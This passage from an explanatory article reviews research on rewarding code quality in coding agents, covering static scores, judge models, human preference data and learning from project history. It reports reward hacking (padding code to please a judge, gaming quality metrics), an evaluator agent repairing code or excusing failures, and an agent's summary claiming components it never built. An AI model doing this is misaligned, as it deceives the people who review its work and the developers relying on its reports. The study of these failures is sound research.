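If that was the only warning, the quality score rises from 0.29 to 1. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's weights, this adds 0.36 to the reward, more than the 0.3 that an agent gets for passing every test. Requiring the tests to pass first wouldn't prevent this gain, because the split exporter still works. A duplication check might prevent it until the agent learned to vary each copy. The human comparison suggests that the Qwen model hadn't used such tricks, but a larger, stronger model trained for longer might find them.

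*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code and found gaming wherever researchers optimised a single automatic score. In one study, effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a formula that combines several static metrics. In another, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the checks of the analysis tool CodeQL.

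Kadam also retested ten techniques on four models, with the same number of model calls for each technique. The baseline was to generate several programs and keep the one ranked best using analysis tools. Two techniques reliably beat this baseline: fine-tuning, and a loop in which the model revises its code after reading the issues a tool reports. They did so only on the number of issues reported by their own tools. Neither gain carried over to cognitive complexity, a judge model's ratings or security tests. The judge rated the revision loop's code lower on every model, even though it had fewer reported issues.

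The baseline also had problems. On two of the models, the programs it chose failed more hidden tests as the number of candidates grew, as Goodhart's law predicts.

These experiments mostly used single Python functions, and fine-tuning isn't the same as reinforcement learning with a quality reward, but they show why a study needs a measure that wasn't used in training. Yao and colleagues counted a program as maintainable if it passed the same kind of check used for the reward, whereas Robeyns and Aitchison asked people to judge the code. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

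A static score can also be accurate but measure the wrong property. In the CodeThread experiment, neither complexity nor length clearly predicted whether the next agent would fail.

### Judges that read a page and judges that use it

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes two judge models for web pages. The simpler one reads a page's source code, looks at still screenshots and fills in a checklist of about 26 items per task. The items cover how the page works and its content, appearance and layout. Only 7% of them concern technical matters.

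On 671 tasks, this judge ranked eight models in much the same order as human annotators did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of the individual comparisons between pages. Errors on single pages can cancel out when a ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, but the individual comparisons matter more for GRPO.

A model in training exploited this kind of judge by padding its code with extra styling and scripts. The reward was meant to improve quality but produced bloat, one of the faults maintainers complain about.

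The other judge uses the page:

1. A planning model reads the task and information about the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model looks at frames from the recording, along with the source code, and scores them against the checklist.

The planner writes all the actions at once because choosing each click separately would take more computation, and an early mistake could spoil the rest of the evaluation. The judge can now detect a menu that doesn't open, however elaborate the code behind it. Training with this judge gave higher test scores than training with either of two static judges, and the length of the code stayed stable. The team attributes this to basing the reward on how the page behaves. The judge still reads the source code, so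 the reward may still favor code that looks impressive to some extent.

The team also used this judge to pick the best of four pages for fine-tuning. A partly trained Qwen model's score rose from 78 to 84 in the team's human evaluation.

This solution is hard to transfer to design quality. The browser-based judge resists padding because it works more like a thorough behavioural test. If it operated the reporting tool, it would get the same three files from either exporter, so it couldn't tell which was better designed. A judge of structure has to read the code, and relying on reading is what made the static judges' scores easy to inflate.

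### An evaluator for whole programs

The team built a third judge for long tasks, in which an agent writes an entire project from a description. This judge is also an agent. It turns the description into a checklist, inspects the code, writes and runs its own tests, and gives a score that is supposed to reflect the overall quality of the code.

The judge needed several rounds of instructions before it graded projects reliably. At first, it often just read the code and approved whatever looked plausible. After the team told it to run tests, it tested small functions but missed projects that failed on startup. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or argued that a failure was acceptable. It also filled its limited context by reading files it didn't need.

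The team measured progress by having the evaluator pick the best of up to four versions of each project. It picked the version that scored highest on the original project's unit tests 57.9% of the time at first and 67.4% after three revisions. A fourth revision, with more prohibitions and procedures, lowered the figure to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best evaluator the team tried, at 70.4%.

The team then used the evaluator to choose training examples, not to supply a reward during reinforcement learning. A small Qwen model scored 11.4 before training. Fine-tuning on 9,139 projects that the evaluator had approved raised this to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of randomly chosen projects. Training for longer on all 19,050 available projects did slightly better, at 24.8, so the evaluator mainly reduced the amount of training data needed.

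These results provide little evidence about how well the evaluator judges design, even though its overall score is meant to cover it. The team checked the evaluator against unit tests, which can't detect a tangled structure. An evaluator that recognised bad design perfectly would score no higher for it, and could score lower if it marked down tangled projects that passed more tests than tidy ones. The team acknowledges that a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish fixing the underlying fault from a workaround that hides the symptom, and leaves a reward that could do so to future work.

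### Rewarding the look of the result

Work on "code aesthetics" sounds closer to design quality than it is. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, use the term for the appearance of what code produces, such as a chart or a web page. They first fine-tuned two models on 358,000 examples, of which 158,000 were charts and the rest web pages. They then continued with GRPO on 20,000 requests for web pages, using a weighted sum of three rewards:

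- **Execution:** a rule-based program checks the page's basic syntax and gives 1 or −1.
- **Static appearance:** GPT-5 looks at a screenshot and gives up to 40 points for following the request, 30 for looks and readability, and 30 for a coherent layout.
- **Interaction:** an agent running on GPT-4o tries out parts of the page and gives a point for each that responds correctly.

The table shows the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model's results during training. Each appearance score in the middle two rows is the sum of its three published parts.

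| Stage of training | Appearance (of 100) | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.3 | 0.67 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 78.1 | 0.62 |
| Then GRPO, with one model scoring the HTML | 79.0 | 0.71 |
| Then GRPO, with all three rewards | 81.9 | 1.04 |

Fine-tuning on good examples accounted for more than half of the gain in appearance but none of the gain in interaction. The full reward improved both. Scoring the HTML without opening the page helped much less, which agrees with the Qwen Team's experience. The finished model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on appearance (81.9 to 81.0) but lower on interaction (1.04 to 1.37).

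The same GPT-5 judge supplied part of the reward and graded the appearance of the results, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences. But Xiao and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human raters 80.9% of the time on 200 pairs of pages, while the raters agreed with one another 68.7% of the time. People also preferred the trained model's pages to those of two larger open models.

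The reward contains almost nothing about how the code is organised. The points for "structure" concern the layout of the page, and only the syntax check evaluates the code itself. A good-looking page would lose no points for having its styling rules pasted into forty places, even though changing one colour would then take forty edits. The study shows that GRPO can improve a quality that requires judgement when a judge can observe it directly. A judge can see nearly everything about a page's appearance in a screenshot, but can't tell from a file of source code which changes the project will need next.

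### Rewards aimed at the code itself

A few projects from 2026 reward code quality directly. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes a score from Pylint, a tool that checks for unused variables, unreachable code, style problems and excessive complexity. This reward is similar to Robeyns and Aitchison's, and an agent could presumably game it in similar ways.

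*BoT-GRPO* (2026) penalises particular lines of the web applications that the model writes, rather than giving every token of an attempt the same advantage. The penalties are based on problems reported by the compiler, a style checker and a judge model that reads the code. Each penalty also spreads to nearby lines and weakens with distance. For the exporter, such a method could in principle discourage the repeated lines without discouraging the rest of the program, but it would still need something to identify those lines correctly. Faults in how distant files relate to each other, such as a pricing rule in the email module, have no single line to penalise.

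*BoT-GRPO* uses a different judge model for evaluation from the ones that supplied the reward, which reduces the risk that the evaluation repeats the reward's bias. All of them are Claude models, though, and may share some preferences. In a further comparison, a judge sees only the finished pages, so the comparison doesn't measure whether the code became easier to maintain.

The most direct attempt comes from a company, Cosine, which sells coding agents. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes how it trained its model Lumen Outpost, starting from the open model Kimi K2.6. Each candidate edit gets a check for correctness and a grade for quality. The grade includes penalties for four faults:

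- unnecessary branching, nesting or over-engineering
- new code that repeats something the project already has
- unused variables, imports and leftover logic
- departures from the conventions of the surrounding code

Cosine grades each edit inside a reconstruction of the surrounding codebase. This gives the grader context that most static scores lack, so it can detect when a new function duplicates a rule the project already has.

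The reward also favours small patches, which is harder to get right. Small patches are easier to review, and agents tend to make unnecessary changes. But a good change sometimes has to be bigger, as when a developer cleans up a confusing module before adding a feature to it. Cosine says the right size depends on the existing code but does not explain how the grader determines it.

Cosine reports that Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher than Kimi K2.6 on Slop-Bench, an improvement of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. Cosine doesn't report results for a control model trained the same way without the quality penalties, so the gain could come partly from the extra training. It also doesn't give the penalties' weights or a blinded human comparison. Robeyns and Aitchison's study includes such a control model and human raters, but it used small models and short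 functions. Kadam lists learned reward models among the least studied ways to improve any aspect of code quality, including maintainability.

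## Learning from human preferences about code

Cosine's reward penalises four faults the company chose in advance. But an engineer who can't list everything that makes a patch good may still be able to tell which of two patches is better, and developers can train a model on many such choices. They can also train it on choices people have already made in their work, such as which pull requests a project merged or what users told an agent to undo.

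### How choices become a reward

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A person compares two outputs for the same task, A and B, and picks one. The model gives each output a score and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals 50% when the scores are the same and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0.

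A reward model is a language model that takes a task and an output and returns such a score. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output), which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. The reward model can then score outputs that nobody has compared, and developers can add its score to the reward.

Suppose 70% of reviewers prefer the modular exporter to the tangled one. The formula then gives a reward difference of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If both designs pass the tests equally often, training with a drift penalty multiplies the ratio of modular to tangled exporters by exp(0.85 / β). With β = 1, a starting ratio of 1:2 rises to 7:6. With β = 0.1, it rises to about 2,400:1, so the agent almost never writes the design that 30% of the reviewers preferred.

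An even split between reviewers can cancel out the difference in scores. Take the drawing program that one programmer organised by shape and another by command. Suppose half of the reviewers belong to a team that keeps adding shapes, and 90% of them prefer the layout by shape. The other half belong to a team that keeps adding commands, and 90% of them prefer the layout by command. Within each team, the preferred layout scores ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 higher than the other. In the pooled data, each layout wins 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of the comparisons, so the difference is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.

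The scores would be the same if every reviewer had tossed a coin, so the reward no longer reflects the disagreement, and the agent again has no reason to choose one layout over the other. If the first team supplied 60% of the reviewers, its layout would win 58% of the comparisons and score 0.32 higher, and training would push the agent towards that layout for both teams. A reward model that is also given the surrounding project could learn both preferences, but only with enough comparisons from each kind of project.

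### Votes on running programs

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from people who could run the code. A visitor to the site asks for a program, and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both programs and shows them side by side once both are ready, so a faster model gains no advantage. The visitor can try the programs, read and edit the code, and then vote for either program, a tie or "both bad".

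The site recorded more than 14,000 conversations with ten models in five months. Visitors got free access to the models instead of payment, and 15 volunteer experts also took part. The researchers kept the 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run, and used them to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry formula.

They then tested how well judge models could predict the votes. Each judge chose between A, B and a tie, first seeing only the conversation and code, and then also the program's output, such as error messages or a screenshot. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

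| Judge model | Correct from the code alone | Correct with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Seeing the output helped 13 of the 15 judges. The accuracy of the other two, both InternVL3 models, fell sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 gained most on requests for diagrams, where its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 71.8%. Even the best judge was wrong on about a third of the votes, so a reward based on its verdicts would contain many errors.

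The gain suggests that people voted largely on what the programs did and how they looked. The site was designed for this kind of judgement, because Zhuo and colleagues argue that people can't reliably judge long code by reading it. Voters could mark which program was more maintainable, but this was optional, and the ranking uses the overall vote.

Voters also had little structure to judge, because the site's standing instructions told the models to put each program in a single file. No voter could object to a pricing rule in the wrong module. A voter who only ran the two exporters would have to choose a tie. The ranking also counts "both bad" as a tie, so it treats two excellent programs the same as two terrible ones. These votes can improve a reward for web pages and games, but they add little information about design.

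### Asking experts about the code itself

Experts can compare the structure of code directly if they see solutions that differ mainly in structure. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,944 pairs of short Python solutions. The solutions in each pair differ in one of four qualities: the number of comments, the division of work into functions (modularity), the time and memory needed (complexity), or readability.

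For modularity, the researchers took existing programs that had no functions, used a small language model to rewrite them with many, and checked the results by hand. They recruited 73 people with a background in software engineering, who each had to pass a test on recognising the differences. Three of them rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option.

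The table shows the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same pair and, for each model, the average distance between its ratings and the mean of the three experts' ratings.

| Quality | Between experts | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 | 1.85 | 1.71 | 2.31 |
| Modularity | 1.81 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.79 |
| Complexity | 1.67 | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
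| Readability | 1.49 | 1.02 | 1.29 | 1.56 |

Two people picking ratings from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average. The experts' ratings of comments therefore agreed hardly more than chance, and their ratings of modularity only a little more. This comparison is rough because it assumes that all six ratings are equally common. But the low agreement fits the finding that METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches their own projects had merged.

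Part of the disagreement may come from missing context. In a separate survey of 25 engineers, Mokhova and colleagues found that the right choice on all four qualities depends on the requirements of the project or company. The raters saw each pair without a surrounding project, so one may have imagined a throwaway script and another a shared library. Their preferences would then cancel out, as with the two drawing-program teams.

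The models' lower figures don't mean that they agree with experts better than experts agree with each other, because each model is compared with the experts' mean rating. If three experts rate a pair 1, 1 and 4, their ratings differ by 2 points on average. A model that answers 2 matches their mean and gets a disagreement of 0, even though no expert gave that rating.

Across the whole dataset, GPT-5 mini's ratings were spread over the scale much like the experts', more so than any other tested model's. But its ratings of individual pairs were among the furthest from the experts'. A reward has to get individual comparisons right, so matching the experts' overall spread is of little use.

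Models' stated preferences were also a poor guide to their choices. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to choose between two written descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between the matching programs, its answers agreed only 25% of the time. Qwen3-8B's answers agreed 90% of the time, but only because it kept picking the option in the same position. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never chose the same one. A developer can detect this bias by asking about each pair in both orders.

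Experts don't always prefer the better code either. On one pair, GPT-5 mini strongly preferred a bubble sort to a merge sort. Bubble sort is simple but becomes very slow on long lists. Mokhova and colleagues present this as an example of brittle reasoning, but two of the three experts also leaned towards the bubble sort.

These ratings cost an estimated 16 cents each. The researchers paid about 14 euros an hour and estimated that an expert could rate 90 pairs in that time, or one every 40 seconds. Asking for written reasons cut the pace to about six pairs an hour and raised the cost to 2.50 euros each. Forty seconds is enough to form an impression of a short function, but not to trace how a change affects a large project. Quick comparisons are therefore likely to favour code that looks well organised, whether or not it is easier to change.

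### What people can check, state or only recognise

Rubrics and judge models depend on someone putting a preference into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's preferences this leaves out. They used decisions people had already made, including whether a project merged a pull request and how many votes an answer received on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They did not ask people for their preferences because, they argue, people who know they are being observed tend to report the reasons they can state.

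For each kind of decision, the researchers compared three predictors:

- The verifiable predictor uses only checks that a program can carry out, such as whether a patch breaks a passing test.
- The articulable predictor adds criteria in words, which a judge model applies to each item.
- The full predictor also learns directly from the text and the recorded decisions, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has described.

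The researchers used several algorithms to search for useful checks and criteria, and estimated how much further searching could add. They also tried to remove misleading clues from the data. Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful item above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | Pull request merged | Stack Overflow votes |
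|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 0.550 | 0.638 |
| Articulable | 0.638 | 0.710 |
| Full | 0.692 | 0.728 |

For pull requests, the full predictor is 0.192 better than guessing. Programmed checks account for 0.050 of this (26%), stated criteria add 0.088 (46%), and patterns that neither captured add the remaining 0.054 (28%). For Stack Overflow votes, programmed checks account for 61% of the improvement, stated criteria for 32% and the remaining patterns for 8%.

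The 28% is the less certain figure, because Spangher and colleagues trained the pull request model differently from the others and so mark its full score as provisional. On two other Stack Overflow decisions, which answer the person asking accepted and which answer won a bounty, the unstated share was 12% and 8%. Tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but can't explain, could account for the unstated share, but the researchers claim only that the other explanations they tested don't.

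These shares describe only the predictable part of each decision, which is small for pull requests. With a score of 0.692, the full predictor ranks a rejected pull request above a merged one almost a third of the time. Much of what decides a merge is chance, one maintainer's personal view, or information that isn't in the text.

The results still support writing rubrics, since stated criteria improved predictions for pull requests more than programmed checks did. But the most predictive criteria were that the message explains what changed and why, that it has a clear layout with links to the issue, and that the change has a single purpose a reviewer can follow. None of these is about architecture. Reviewers have good reasons to want them, but an agent could get most of the credit by writing a better description of the same tangled exporter.

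The researchers also tested the effect of selecting for stated criteria alone. They generated many responses to the same prompts, mostly outside software, and ranked them with both the articulable and full predictors. The full predictor's top response was at about the 70th percentile in the articulable predictor's ranking, while the articulable predictor's top response reached only about the 60th in the full predictor's. Selecting for what people can state therefore loses more of the unstated part of their preferences than selecting with the full predictor loses of the stated part. The researchers did not train a model on either predictor, so the effect of a full training run is unknown.

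### Reactions during real work

People who use a coding agent for their own work judge it without being asked. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team collected about 125,000 sessions in which senior engineers at its company worked with a coding assistant. A judge model labelled each of the engineers' replies as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to what the assistant had just done. "No, revert it" is clearly negative. Engineers can also implicitly approve of a change by accepting it and adding a new requirement, or reject it by repeating the same request in other words.

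The judge had to quote the words that supported each label and choose neutral if in doubt. It also recorded whether a complaint was fair, since users sometimes reject work that did what they had asked. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive, as people rarely praise an assistant for doing what they asked.

This data contains no pairs, so the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't apply. The team's method, Span-KTO, divides each session into spans, each covering the assistant's response to one request. Training makes the spans that users liked more probable than they were under the starting model, and the spans they disliked less probable. The model learns to imitate the neutral spans.

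The team compared Span-KTO with ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates every span regardless of the reaction. Span-KTO scored 28.1% on Aone-bench, a private benchmark of software tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 14.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 59.8% and 54.2%. Simply dropping the disliked spans lowered the model's average on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%, evidently because those spans still contained useful work.

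The gains show that a model can learn from users' reactions, but they don't show that the code became better designed, because the benchmarks measure whether the agent completes the task. Most of the negative reactions weren't about design either. Errors in carrying out the task accounted for 56.6% of them and misunderstood requests for 21.1%. When the team later scored the trained models' behaviour, it added categories for omissions, unrequested work, inefficiency and poor communication, but had none for the structure of the code.

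Timing probably explains part of this. A user notices immediately if a program crashes or the assistant edits the wrong file. If the assistant pastes the shipping rule into three places, the fees are still right and the user moves on. The duplication causes trouble only when someone changes the rule, perhaps months later. By then the session is over, and a different engineer may have to fix the problem. The training data still records the original change as neutral or even approved.

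In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe feedback from real use as noisy, delayed and sparse. To address the shortage, they train a critic, a model that scores an agent's work, to predict 24 features of the agent's behaviour that are visible in the record of a session, along with human feedback where it exists. When the critic chose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench task, the success rate was 15.9 percentage points higher than with a random choice, counting only tasks where the choice could affect the result. This method helps when most sessions have no human feedback, but the critic can't learn about a design fault that left no trace in the session and that nobody has reported.

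Rewarding immediate approval can also reward an agent for making a good impression. In the data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues, one agent's closing message listed reusable components that it hadn't built. A user who trusted the message would have accepted the work. The Qwen Team decided against fitting a reward model to users' reactions because a stronger agent would learn to exploit its errors. Training on past sessions avoids part of this problem, since the agent can't keep trying new answers on a judge until one scores well. But the team wants to repeat the process with sessions from each new model. If confident summaries get quick approval, later rounds of training will reinforce such summaries.

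### Learning a project's conventions from its history

A project's past changes are another record of what its maintainers prefer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, have an agent study this record before it starts work, much as a new employee might. The method doesn't change the model. The agent instead builds up a document of notes:

1. The agent receives a description of a past change and the code as it was before, and writes its own patch without seeing the real one.
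2. It then sees the patch that the project accepted and compares the two.
3. It updates its notes on the project's conventions, existing helper functions and module boundaries, and removes any that the accepted patch contradicts.

After studying several changes, the agent reads these notes whenever it gets a new task. The comparison in the second step focuses the notes on mistakes this agent makes. For example, if the agent writes its own currency rounding where the accepted patch called a shared helper, it can record that the helper exists.

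The researchers tested this on an internal project in which experts had reviewed every change. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 studied past changes and then attempted seven later ones. It studied either all 24 past changes or only those in the same category as the new task. It worked through them either in order, improving one set of notes, or in parallel, merging the notes at the end.

The table compares the agent with and without notes. File overlap is the number of files that both the agent and the human developer changed, divided by the number that either changed. Extra length is how much longer the agent's patch was than the developer's.

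| How the agent studied | File overlap, without → with notes | Extra length, without → with notes |
|---|---|---|
| In order, all changes | 61% → 80% | 159% → 69% |
| In parallel, same category | 68% → 80% | 88% → 62% |
| In parallel, all changes | 72% → 81% | 106% → 80% |
| In order, same category | 71% → 71% | 113% → 122% |

The notes helped in three of the four set-ups, but the gains are less certain than they look. The agent without notes does the same job in every row, yet its file overlap ranged from 61% to 72%, so some of the 19-point gain in the first row may come from an unlucky run without notes. With only seven tasks, one task can also change the average a lot. In one case, the agent with notes edited exactly the right file and the agent without them edited an unrelated one, which alone added 14 points to the average gain.

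Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also compared the patches, but no human reviewer checked their verdicts. Li and colleagues break down the verdicts for only one set-up. There, the patches written with notes won more often on avoiding redundant code (54% to 41%) and on following the logic of the human patch (50% to 25%), but lost more often on code style (27% to 38%). The agent seems to have learned from the notes where changes belong and what code it could reuse, but not how to write like the project's developers.

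Even so, this approach avoids some problems with votes and ratings. The preferences all come from one project, so another team with opposite needs can't cancel them out. The accepted patches already exist, so nobody has to be paid to compare code. The project's history can also contain evidence that appears only after a coding session ends. If a developer later replaces three copies of a rule with one function, an agent that studies that change can learn what was wrong with the copies. But it won't learn from problems that nobody fixed or from changes that the project rejected.

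A project's history also changes as agents write more of it, which is already happening in de Icaza's terminal library. If maintainers merge agents' patches because the code works, without correcting its structure, an agent that studies the history will learn other agents' habits as the project's conventions. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a project with expert review, which many projects don't have.

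Standards could also change for good reasons. If agents do most of the maintenance and reliably find every copy of a rule, duplication will do less harm than it does now, and engineers may reasonably stop objecting to it. A reward model trained on their earlier choices would still penalise it. New comparisons would update the model, but the people making them would have become used to reading agents' code. It would then be hard to tell whether reviewers had changed their minds because duplication had become less harmful or because they had stopped noticing it.
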